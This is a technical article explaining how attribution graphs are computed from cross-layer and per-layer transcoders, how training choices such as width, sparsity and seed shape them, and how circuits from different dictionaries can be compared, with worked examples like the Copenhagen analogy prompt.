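# How attribution graphs depend on the way their transcoders were trained

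## How a transcoder turns a prompt into an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at its next word on one prompt. Its nodes represent the words of the prompt, learned features such as "the word *digital*" or "inside an acronym", and the candidate outputs. Each arrow has a number showing how much one node raised or lowered the value of another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and several groups have since rebuilt it for open models. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe the internal computation of neural networks in terms a person can follow.

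The features in such a graph belong to a transcoder, a separate network that researchers train to imitate one kind of layer in the language model. They choose its architecture, training text, random seed, number of features, and limit on how many features can be active at once. Different choices can produce a different set of features, and the graph describes the model's computation in terms of the set that the chosen transcoder learned.

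### From MLP layers to features

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. In each layer, attention heads first copy information from earlier positions and add it to the stream. At each position, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then adds an output computed from that position's vector alone. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of everything earlier components added to it. After the last layer, the model compares the stream with one vector per vocabulary item. The resulting scores, called logits, determine the probabilities of the next token.

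The MLP's own neurons don't work well as graph nodes because they are seldom exactly zero and a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons. Dictionary learning is meant to separate the concepts by using a much wider set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Each unit is called a feature, and the full set from one training run is called a dictionary.

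The most common kind of dictionary, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), reconstructs an activation from that same activation. This is enough to list what a vector contains, but *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a drawback for tracing circuits. The path from an SAE feature before an MLP to one after it runs through many nonlinear neurons, and the strength of that link changes with every input. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input, so it bridges the nonlinearity. In a small blind test on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 features from an SAE on the MLP's inputs.

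### The equations

Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream as it enters the MLP of layer $\ell$, and $y^{\ell}$ the MLP's output, both at one token position. A cross-layer transcoder, the kind that Ameisen and colleagues used, first computes feature activations:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

Each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}$ is the encoder vector of one feature. Its dot product with $x^{\ell}$ is the feature's preactivation, and JumpReLU sets the preactivation to zero if it falls below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it alone. The transcoder then rebuilds the MLP output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

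$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A feature thus has one encoder vector but several decoder vectors, one for every layer from its own to the last. If only the term with $\ell' = \ell$ remains, the result is a per-layer transcoder:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell}\, a^{\ell}$$

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, compare the two versions using the same encoder for both. Some implementations, including theirs, also add bias terms. With the same number of features, a cross-layer transcoder for a model of $L$ layers has about $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders. Its layers must also be trained together, because a feature in layer 3, for example, helps to reconstruct the MLP output of layer 10.

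Training minimizes the sum of two losses. One is the reconstruction error over all layers:

$$L_{\mathrm{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\rVert^2$$

The other is a penalty that keeps the number of active features low:

$$L_{\mathrm{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \lVert W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

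Here $N$ is the number of features per layer, $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings the researcher picks, and $W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of feature $i$'s decoder vectors. The tanh function rises from zero and flattens out at one, so the penalty roughly counts active features. The older L1 penalty of Dunefsky and colleagues grows in proportion to the activations, so it also shrinks them. Without the decoder norm, training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector.

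Because of the concatenation, a feature that writes to ten layers adds at most $\lambda$ per token to the loss, whereas ten features that each write to one layer can add up to $10\lambda$. Training a cross-layer transcoder therefore favors one early feature that writes to many layers over a series of features that relay the same information. This makes the attribution graphs compact, even if the model itself works in several steps.

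### The local replacement model

A researcher can replace a model's MLPs with a trained transcoder. The result, called the replacement model, is a rough copy of the original. When Ameisen and colleagues used their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's top next token matched the original's on about half of their test prompts. Errors in early layers compound in later ones.

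For a single prompt there is a way around this, which *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes step by step in its account of the algorithm. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) starts by running the original model on the prompt and recording, at each layer and position, the part of the MLP output that the transcoder missed:

$$e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$$

The algorithm adds this error vector back as a constant. It also freezes the attention patterns (how strongly each position draws on each earlier one) and the denominators of the normalization layers at their values from the original run. The resulting local replacement model behaves exactly like the original, but only on this prompt, because the error vectors and frozen values are specific to it.

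Freezing removes every nonlinearity except the features' own activation functions. A feature's preactivation is then a weighted sum of what earlier nodes wrote to the residual stream, so it can be split exactly into their contributions. However, the graph doesn't show why the model attended where it did. On a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends in "Aunt", the graph traces the output "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model located that earlier token.

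### Nodes and edges

The graph has a node for each prompt token, each active feature at each position, the error at each layer and position, and each output logit under study. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025), an open-source library for the method, selects the logits of the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. The graph omits inactive features by default, so it does not show a feature that mattered because something suppressed it.

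Error nodes carry the vectors $e^{\ell}$. They influence later nodes but have no incoming edges, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report in a 2025 review by several laboratories that many graphs have too many error nodes for anyone to trace the important circuits.

The edge from a source feature $s$, at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, to a target feature $t$, at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$, has the weight

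$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{\mathrm{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

An edge weight is the amount a source feature contributes to a target feature's preactivation. The source has activation $a_s$ and writes its decoder vectors, scaled by that activation, into the residual stream at each layer between itself and the target. The matrix $J$, the Jacobian of the model with all nonlinearities frozen, maps these vectors to the target's layer and position along every route through residual connections and attention heads. Taking the dot product of each result with the target's encoder vector and summing over layers gives the edge weight. For example, if a feature for the word "digital" has activation 2 and the rest of the product is 0.3, the edge weight is exactly 0.6. With per-layer transcoders, the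 sum has a single term because each feature writes to only one layer. For two features at the same position, ignoring attention, the edge weight reduces to the formula of Dunefsky and colleagues, which multiplies the source's activation by the dot product of its decoder vector and the target's encoder vector.

For an edge that starts at an error node or a token, the error vector or token embedding replaces the activation and decoder. For an edge that ends at a logit, the logit's input vector replaces the encoder. One backward pass through the model gives all the edges into one target.

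### Influence, scores and pruning

Raw edge weights say little about which nodes matter to the output, since most influence travels over several steps. To add up the routes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. Call the resulting matrix $\hat{A}$, with targets as rows and sources as columns. Its powers give the strength of paths of two steps, three steps and so on, and the total is

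$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

The entry $B_{t,u}$ is the influence of node $u$ on node $t$ along all paths. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write out the two standard quality scores in these terms. If $t$ is the output logit and $E$ the set of token nodes, the replacement score is

$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e \in E} B_{t,e}$$

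Every path traced backward from the logit ends at a token or at an error node, so this is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without starting at an error. The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each feature node and for the logit, let $f_v$ be the share of its input that comes from tokens and features. Then

$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

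where the logit itself counts with weight one.

The completeness and replacement scores can differ widely. Suppose a logit gets 80% of its input from feature F, F gets 80% from feature G, and G gets 80% from a token, with the rest coming from error nodes in each case. Completeness is 0.8 because 80% of every node's input is accounted for, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. A dictionary that produces longer chains therefore scores lower on replacement even if each step is just as well explained, which matters when comparing architectures.

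Neither score measures how readable a graph is. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from the model's own MLP neurons, and when all the neurons are included, the replacement score is a perfect 1.0. Such a graph is complete, but it has all the clutter that dictionaries are meant to remove. Replacement scores are therefore comparable only at a similar L0, the average number of features active per token.

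Even a sparse graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it. The algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the logits, keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total influence, and then does the same for edges with a threshold of 98%. Ameisen and colleagues chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. Typically, about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges remain. On one acronym prompt, with pruned nodes counted as errors, a node threshold of 95% left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, while the default of 80% left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70.

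In the last step, a researcher groups related features into supernodes by hand. For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researcher merges them into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering but found no method good enough. The diagrams in published work mostly show supernodes, so they reflect the researcher's judgment about which features belong together.

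### Where the training choices enter

In the edge formula, only $J$ is determined entirely by the model and the prompt. The encoder and decoder vectors come from the dictionary, and the activation $a_s$ depends on the dictionary as well as the model and the prompt. The only edges that don't depend on the dictionary are those that run directly from a token to a logit.

The transcoder's architecture affects the graph through the sum in the decoder equation, which sets how many layers a feature can write to. The edge formula covers the same layers, so a chain of five similar features in a per-layer graph can become a single edge in a cross-layer graph.

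The features also depend on the training text. The losses above are for one token, but training averages them over billions, so common patterns in the text influence the features most. Ameisen and colleagues used only pretraining text for the 18-layer model, which had only been pretrained, and mixed in finetuning data for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Zhuo and colleagues filter out tokens with extremely large activations, nearly all of which are the first token of a sequence. When a prompt differs from the training text, error nodes tend to take the place of features. In the graph for a jailbreak attempt written in garbled capitals and misspellings, almost every node on the garbled tokens was an error node.

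Width, written $N$ in the penalty, is the number of rows in each encoder matrix, summed over layers for a cross-layer dictionary. It sets how many candidate nodes exist and affects how specific they are, since a wider dictionary may split one general feature into several narrow ones.

The sparsity setting, $\lambda$ together with $c$, determines which activations stay above zero and so which candidates become nodes on a given prompt. It is hard to vary alone because, as Lindsey and colleagues found, $\lambda$, $c$ and the learning rate interact. For Haiku, the Anthropic team also had to raise the penalty as the dictionary grew, because L0 otherwise rose with it. TopK, an alternative to JumpReLU, fixes the number of active features by keeping only the $k$ largest preactivations. Zhuo and colleagues select these across all layers together, which fixes the total but lets each layer's share vary.

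The random seed sets the initial values of the encoder and decoder matrices and the order of the shuffled training tokens, though it appears in none of the formulas. The loss doesn't guarantee that two seeds will produce the same features, even when both runs end with the same reconstruction error.

### Why an exact match proves little

The error nodes guarantee that the local replacement model reproduces the original's logits exactly, so the match is not evidence for the graph. At the first layer, the transcoder outputs some estimate $\hat{y}$ of the MLP output $y$, and the error node adds $y - \hat{y}$, so the sum is $y$ whatever $\hat{y}$ was. The second layer therefore receives the same residual stream as in the original model, and the argument repeats up to the logits. The logits would still match if the transcoders had random, untrained weights, or if their decoders were all zero and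 the error nodes carried the entire MLP output.

Small errors are better evidence that a transcoder computes its output the way the model does, but they don't prove it. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, points out that a transcoder can have low error on its training text and still use a different mechanism, much as two different sorting algorithms return the same list. If the transcoder must match the model's state after every layer, its mechanism has fewer ways to differ, just as the sorting algorithms would if their memory had to match after every step. But it can still differ within a single layer, as it does in a transcoder Olah constructs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a toy case of a difference across layers, in which the traced circuit matches the model's behavior but hides the multiple steps the model takes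 to produce it.

Ameisen and colleagues call the missing property mechanistic faithfulness, meaning how closely the substitute follows the original's steps in computing its output. They could not guarantee it and tested for it afterward by perturbing features. A path in an attribution graph may therefore show how the model computes its answer, or it may just be an easy way for this particular dictionary to reproduce the layer outputs.

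## Deciding what counts as the same circuit

One way to test whether a traced path reflects the model's computation or the choice of transcoder is to trace the same prompt with a second transcoder and compare the graphs. The result depends on how strictly we define a match. Two graphs will usually count as different if every feature has to reappear, but seldom if they only need similar verbal summaries.

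### One activation, two descriptions

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and an earlier layer writes the vector (3, 4) to it. Dictionary A has two features, with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Dictionary B has one feature, with decoder vector (0.6, 0.8). Both dictionaries reconstruct the vector exactly. A's features have activations of 3 and 4, and B's feature has an activation of 5, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

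A later feature, the target, has the encoder vector (1, 1), and nothing between a source and the target alters the activation. Each edge weight is then the source's activation times the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector.

| Dictionary | Decoder vector | Activation | Edge to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| A | (0, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 7 |

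The target receives 7 in both graphs. That total is the dot product of the activation (3, 4) and (1, 1), so it doesn't depend on A or B. The division into 3 and 4 comes from dictionary A alone. A third dictionary that split the same activation into (5, 5) and (−2, −1) would produce edges of 10 and −3.

The totals agree even when a dictionary reconstructs badly, because the error node adds whatever the features miss. If each feature's encoder vector equals its decoder vector and the activation changes to (4, 3), B's feature has an activation of 4.8 and an edge of 6.72, and the error node adds the missing 0.28. Agreement on totals is therefore as uninformative as the exact match of the logits in a local replacement model. It also requires both graphs to have the same target. In a real comparison the target is usually a feature too, with an encoder vector from one of the dictionaries, and only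 the output logits are certain to be the same in both graphs.

### Four standards, from strict to loose

The strictest standard requires both graphs to have the same features and the same edges. Every feature needs a counterpart that detects the same thing and writes the same thing, and the edges between counterparts need equal weights. The features' order in the dictionary and their scale don't matter. Doubling a feature's encoder vector and threshold and halving its decoder vectors leaves the transcoder's output unchanged but doubles every edge into that feature. Edge weights are therefore comparable only after rescaling, for example by making the edges into each node sum to one, as the influence calculation does. A and B fail this standard because they have different numbers of features.

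A looser standard allows different features as long as they span the same subspace, meaning that combinations of either set produce the same vectors. The pair (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) meets this standard because it spans the same plane as A's features. B's single feature spans only a line in that plane, so it fails. This difference isn't visible in the graph for (3, 4), because that activation lies on the line, but the graph for (4, 3) has an error node. Comparing subspaces therefore requires the dictionaries themselves or many prompts.

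An even looser standard is that both graphs support the same supernode description, with the same groups of features and the same connections between groups. If a researcher merges A's two features, the resulting supernode has an edge of 7, like B's feature. The merger also follows the practice of Ameisen and colleagues, who generally want the members of a supernode to affect later nodes in the same direction, which features with the edges of 10 and −3 would not do.

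This standard leaves a lot of room for judgment. For a prompt about the sport Michael Jordan plays, Ameisen and colleagues included in one supernode a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan", because its response to the name was the part relevant to the prompt. That's reasonable for reading one graph, but when comparing two, a researcher could keep regrouping features until the graphs agree. In the extreme, a single supernode containing everything fits any graph. Researchers should fix the groups for both graphs before comparing the edges.

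Under the last standard, two graphs show the same circuit if they give the same predictions about interventions on the original model, even if their contents differ. Both A and B predict that removing (3, 4) from the residual stream lowers the target's preactivation by 7. A also predicts that removing only (3, 0) lowers it by 3. B has no feature for (3, 0), but a user of B could calculate the same drop from the target's encoder vector. No intervention on this activation can distinguish the two descriptions of the target's input. Other prompts might give a reason to prefer one. If the model often writes (3, 0) by itself, A describes it with one feature, while B needs an error node.

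The intervention standard allows the most variation between graphs, but it is the only one of the four that involves the original model. Two graphs can share every feature and edge and still both be wrong about the model. For instance, graphs from two cross-layer transcoders may both include a shortcut that the model doesn't take, because both transcoders were trained with the same sparsity penalty, which favors the shortcut.

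Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, grade claims about a feature on a related scale of six levels:

1. Representation: some decoder can read information about the feature from the activations.
2. Accessibility: a decoder of a stated kind can read the feature's value to a stated accuracy.
3. Identification: a method recovers the feature's own direction, up to order, sign and scale.
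4. Functional substitution: the model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation.
5. Causal deployment: changing the feature changes behavior through the pathway in question.
6. Mechanistic faithfulness: the account predicts the results of interventions to which nobody fitted it.

Requiring the same features means requiring identification, and the intervention standard belongs with the top two levels. None of the levels concerns groups of features, so the scale doesn't cover explanations in terms of supernodes. Shi and colleagues also warn that evidence for one level doesn't establish another. For example, a decoder can read a feature's value accurately even when the underlying dictionary cannot be identified.

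### Matching features and edges

To test whether two transcoders learned the same features, researchers usually compare the features' decoder vectors by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two features count as a match if their similarity is above some threshold.

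A common threshold for matching features is a cosine similarity of 0.7, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) chose for SAEs on GPT-2 in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They added features from a wider SAE to a narrower one, one at a time. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the narrower SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, while more similar features tended to worsen it by duplicating existing ones. For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, they set the threshold at 0.4. The 0.7 threshold therefore marks where features became redundant in one set of SAEs. It is a lenient test of whether two features are the same, because two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart and each accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length.

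In the example, B's feature has a cosine of 0.6 with A's first feature, (1, 0), and 0.8 with its second, (0, 1). At a threshold of 0.7, only A's second feature has a match in B, and the matched features still have different edges, 4 and 7. At a threshold of 0.9, neither of A's features has a match.

Comparing decoder vectors also leaves out each feature's encoder vector, so two features can count as a match and still have different causes in the graph. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature has several decoder vectors, which a researcher can compare layer by layer or as one long vector.

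A matching rule must also cover the case where two features have the same closest counterpart. Many-to-one matching pairs both features with it. One-to-one matching gives each feature at most one partner, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature a₁ has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with b₁ and 0.8 with b₂, while a₂ has 0.85 with b₁ and 0.3 with b₂. Many-to-one matching pairs both a₁ and a₂ with b₁. The Hungarian algorithm pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, for a total of 1.65, because the alternative totals only 1.2.

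*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used many-to-one matching on SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Many-to-one matching takes less compute than one-to-one matching, and it gives each feature its own reappearance rate, the share of other seeds in which some feature matches it. Switching to one-to-one matching with the Hungarian algorithm hardly changed which features had a match. The choice of matching rule should matter more between dictionaries of different widths. If a wide dictionary splits one general feature into three specific ones, all three can match the general feature under a many-to-one rule, but at most one can under a one-to-one rule.

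Gerasimov and colleagues measured the agreement between the two rules with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number of items in either. They obtained 0.978 for the sets of matched features. The same index can compare the edges of two graphs once the nodes have counterparts:

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{|\mathcal{E}_A \cap \mathcal{E}_B|}{|\mathcal{E}_A \cup \mathcal{E}_B|}$$

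where $\mathcal{E}_A$ and $\mathcal{E}_B$ are the two sets of edges. At a cosine threshold of 0.7, the example's graphs share one edge out of two, for an index of 0.5. At 0.9 they share none out of three, and the index is 0. If a researcher first merges A's features into a supernode and treats it as the counterpart of B's feature, the index is 1. The index also ignores edge weights, so an edge that just survives pruning in one graph and just fails to in the other counts as a full disagreement. A Jaccard score means little unless the matching threshold, the pruning threshold and any grouping accompany it.

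### Translating one graph into another

Matching pairs of features can't detect that several features in one dictionary jointly do the work of a different set in another. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, handles this case with a transfer theorem for SAEs. Take an SAE at one layer and another at the next, both from training run A. Put the upstream decoder vectors in the columns of $D_A$ and the downstream encoder vectors in the rows of $E_A$, and let $J$ be the Jacobian of the model between the two layers. The graph is then the matrix

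$$W_A = E_A\, J\, D_A$$

Each entry is the rate at which one downstream feature's preactivation rises with one upstream feature's activation. Multiplying an entry by the upstream feature's activation gives an edge weight as in an attribution graph. A second run, B, has its own matrix $W_B = E_B\, J\, D_B$ with the same $J$.

Now suppose that A's vectors are combinations of B's, so that $D_A = D_B M$ and $E_A = N E_B$. Each column of $M$ lists how much of each upstream feature in B goes into one upstream feature in A, and each row of $N$ does the same for a downstream feature. Substituting gives

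$$W_A = (N E_B)\, J\, (D_B M) = N\, W_B\, M$$

B's graph and the two maps are therefore enough to compute A's graph exactly, without pairing any features. The widths may differ, and B's vectors don't have to be combinations of A's.

The (3, 4) example shows why the direction of translation matters. B's vector is 0.6 of A's first vector plus 0.8 of its second. A's two features each have a weight of 1 to the target, so B's weight is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Multiplying that by B's activation of 5 gives the edge of 7. The reverse translation is impossible because no multiple of (0.6, 0.8) equals A's first vector, (1, 0).

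Translation becomes possible if B gains a second feature, (0.8, −0.6), with a weight of 0.2 to the target. A's first vector is 0.6 of B's first vector plus 0.8 of its second, and 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1, which matches A's weight. But the new feature is perpendicular to (3, 4), so it is inactive on this prompt, and an attribution graph would leave it out. Without it, the translation yields weights of 0.84 and 1.12 instead of 1 and 1. The edges become 2.52 and 4.48 instead of 3 and 4, though they still add up to 7. Li's theorem says that a graph limited to its active features translates exactly if the maps put no weight on inactive features of B, a condition this example doesn't meet. So two dictionaries can contain the same information about a circuit even when the graphs people normally look at do not.

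Trained dictionaries never fit each other exactly. Li measures how much survives with a graph reconstruction score. For one ordered pair of runs $q$, with $W_{A,t}$ the true graph at token position $t$ and $\widehat{W}_{A,t}$ the translated one, the score is

$$s_q = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert W_{A,t} - \widehat{W}_{A,t} \rVert_F^2}{\sum_t \lVert W_{A,t} \rVert_F^2}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries. Li then averages $s_q$ over pairs of runs. A perfect translation scores 1, an empty graph scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. In the example, the weights 0.84 and 1.12 score 1 − 0.04/2 = 0.98. Because the entries are squared, a few heavy connections can dominate the score.

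The maps also have to be sparse for the score to mean much. Li's SAEs have 16,384 features in a residual stream of 512 dimensions. Any 512 linearly independent vectors can be combined to produce every vector in that space, so an exact but useless translation is nearly always available. Li therefore approximates each vector of A greedily, adding the vector of B that best fits the remainder and then readjusting all the coefficients. The search stops when the fit is as good as a single vector with a cosine of 0.9, or at 32 vectors. Unlike the theorem, it allows only nonnegative coefficients. Between training seeds, these maps scored 0.57, compared with 0.22 for one-to-one matching and almost zero for random maps of equal sparsity. This is good evidence that one-to-one matching understates how much two SAE graphs have in common, though 0.57 is well short of a full translation.

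Li's proof and measurements concern SAEs. The algebra also applies at least to per-layer transcoders, because their edge formula has the same three factors when $J$ is the Jacobian with nonlinearities frozen, but the scores may be different for transcoders. The condition is harder to meet for a cross-layer transcoder, since the same map $M$ would have to reproduce a feature's decoder vectors at every layer the feature writes to.

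### Three positions on what a graph describes

Ameisen and colleagues treat an attribution graph as a source of hypotheses about the original model. The nodes suggest which features matter, and the edges suggest how. Researchers test these hypotheses by changing features in the original model and checking the effects. This position relies on the intervention standard and, in practice, on supernodes, because Ameisen and colleagues mostly perturb those. It doesn't require another dictionary to contain the same features.

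Interventions can do little to tell circuits apart. Ameisen and colleagues describe their own validation as very coarse. They usually perturb several features together, check the direction of the effects, and use the layer that gives the largest effect. The case studies mostly came out as predicted, which supports the supernode explanations, but graphs that divide the same influence differently could pass the same tests. In the (3, 4) example, suppressing A's pair of features is the same intervention as suppressing B's single feature.

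Leask and colleagues argue that SAEs don't find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Narrow SAEs miss features that wider ones have, and features in wide SAEs often break down into parts. For example, a feature for "Einstein" splits into "scientist", "Germany" and others. They conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and advise trying several sizes on the task at hand. They leave open whether canonical units exist at all.

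This argument applies the strictest standard and concludes that SAEs fail it. If it extends to transcoders, the number of nodes on a path and the split of influence among them are unlikely to be facts about the model. It doesn't refute Ameisen and colleagues, who can accept that the units are chosen for convenience and still test whether the predictions come true. The two positions conflict only when someone treats a single edge between two named features as part of the model.

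Gerasimov and colleagues take a middle position based on the subspace standard. They argue that some individual features fail to reappear under a new seed, but the subspaces those features span do. To test this, they collected the decoder vectors of the features in one SAE that reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. The main directions of this set also accurately captured the corresponding set from another run. On this view, a missing feature often means that the second SAE learned different axes for the same subspace, as with A's features and the pair (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6).

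Leask and colleagues varied the SAE's width, while Gerasimov and colleagues varied only the initialization, so their results disagree less than they seem to. An SAE with fewer features may lack information that a wider one has, whereas an SAE of the same width trained from another seed may have the same information arranged differently. Gerasimov and colleagues present the shared subspaces as evidence for one cause of instability and don't claim that it explains every unstable feature.

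The unstable features occupy about 60% as many effective dimensions as the whole activation space, so a shared subspace of that size is weak evidence that two attribution graphs share a circuit with a handful of nodes. The comparison also covers only decoder vectors at one layer, while an edge depends on the target's encoder vector as well. Encoder vectors seem harder to translate between seeds. In Li's SAEs, sparse combinations from another seed fitted 71% of the upstream decoder vectors closely enough, but only 24% of the downstream encoder vectors.

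## Choosing between per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

A researcher who trains a transcoder first has to decide how many layers each feature can write to. Ameisen and colleagues trained both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model, and switching to cross-layer features improved their graph scores more than any other change to the method. But a feature that can write to later layers can also skip steps that the model takes, so the graph with the higher score isn't necessarily closer to what the model does.

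### Amplification chains

In many language models, the residual stream vector grows exponentially longer with depth. Each layer divides the stream by its size before reading it, so anything an early layer wrote becomes a smaller share of what later layers read unless they write more of it. Suppose an early MLP writes a vector of length 1 for "Copenhagen" when the stream has a length of 10, so that the vector makes up a tenth of what the next layer reads. Once the stream has grown to a length of 40, the same vector makes up only a fortieth, and later MLPs have to add another 3 units in its direction to bring it back to a tenth. Ameisen and colleagues observed this growth in their 18-layer model, and other researchers had already found it in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families.

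With per-layer transcoders, each of those later MLPs needs its own "Copenhagen" feature, which the earlier "Copenhagen" features activate. The graph contains an amplification chain, a series of similar features that activate one another in turn. Draye and colleagues cite these duplicates as one reason graphs grow to hundreds of nodes. A cross-layer feature makes the chain unnecessary because it reads "Copenhagen" once, in an early layer, and its other decoder vectors supply what the later MLPs add.

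The idea goes back to Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), who explained it using SAEs in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. In their hypothetical example, two features persist in the residual stream for five layers, and MLPs along the way combine them into a third feature, which also persists. Separate SAEs for each layer would find 13 features, most of which only cause their own copies in the next layer. A dictionary that shares features across layers would need three. They already warned that the causal description from such a dictionary would probably differ from the model's own.

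The shorter description, which uses one feature for several layers, can lose information, depending on what the later layers do. If the MLPs in layers 5 and 6 both compute parts of the same feature from the same earlier information, and layer 6 doesn't use what layer 5 wrote, a single feature is the better description. The 2024 note calls this cross-layer superposition. In amplification, layer 6 reads what layer 5 wrote and only writes more of it, so a single feature omits a causal step without changing the content. If layer 6 instead reads "Copenhagen" from layer 5 and writes "Denmark", a single feature for both layers hides part of the computation.

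The training loss doesn't distinguish cross-layer superposition from one layer producing a feature and the next amplifying it, and the two are hard to tell apart after training as well. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a shared dictionary on the residual stream of an 18-layer model, many features built up gradually over several layers. They point out that both would produce this pattern.

### The Copenhagen example

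Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose correct completion is "Denmark". The per-layer graph contains a path of length seven made up entirely of "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer graph collapses them all into features in layer 1, so the researcher doesn't have to recognize and merge the near-duplicates by hand. This also makes tracing more reliable, because if a per-layer dictionary lacks even one feature in the chain, an error node replaces it and the trace stops.

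The per-layer graph also shows "Copenhagen" features activating a "Denmark" feature, after which features for the city and the country keep reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph lacks this loop, so the two graphs predict different results for the same intervention. If the per-layer graph is right, suppressing "Denmark" in a middle layer should weaken "Copenhagen" in the layers above. In the cross-layer graph, the "Copenhagen" features depend only on the input to layer 1, so no change in a middle layer can affect them. Ameisen and colleagues count the missing loop as a failure of mechanistic faithfulness only to the extent that the original model has it, and they leave open whether it does.

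### Why long paths score badly

Ameisen and colleagues use the influence calculation to measure path length, weighting each number of steps by its share of the influence from tokens to the logit. The table compares two 10-million-feature dictionaries for the 18-layer model.

| Measure | Cross-layer | Per-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
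| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The two transcoders have nearly the same completeness but very different replacement scores. Path length can explain the gap, because every extra step loses another share to error nodes. Raising completeness to the power of path length gives about 0.60 for the cross-layer transcoder (0.80^2.3) and about 0.40 for the per-layer one (0.78^3.7), both close to the measured replacement scores.

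This calculation is only a rough illustration. Ameisen and colleagues list the path lengths with graphs of an analogy about capitals and the scores with graphs of a different prompt. The calculation also uses the average length for every path and the average completeness for every node. Still, with paths of 2.3 steps, the per-layer dictionary would score about 0.56, which suggests that most of its disadvantage comes from the number of steps and little from how well it explains each one.

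The replacement score therefore can't show which architecture is more faithful. If the model passes information through seven stages, a graph that shows all seven loses some influence to error nodes at each stage, so it scores lower than a graph that skips them. The same score difference would appear whether the cross-layer dictionary had removed redundant copies or real steps.

### Comparisons at equal size and cost

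If features are spread evenly over the 17 MLP layers of the 18-layer model, a cross-layer dictionary with 10 million features has about five times as many parameters as a per-layer dictionary with the same number of features. Some of the cross-layer dictionary's lead could come from these extra parameters.

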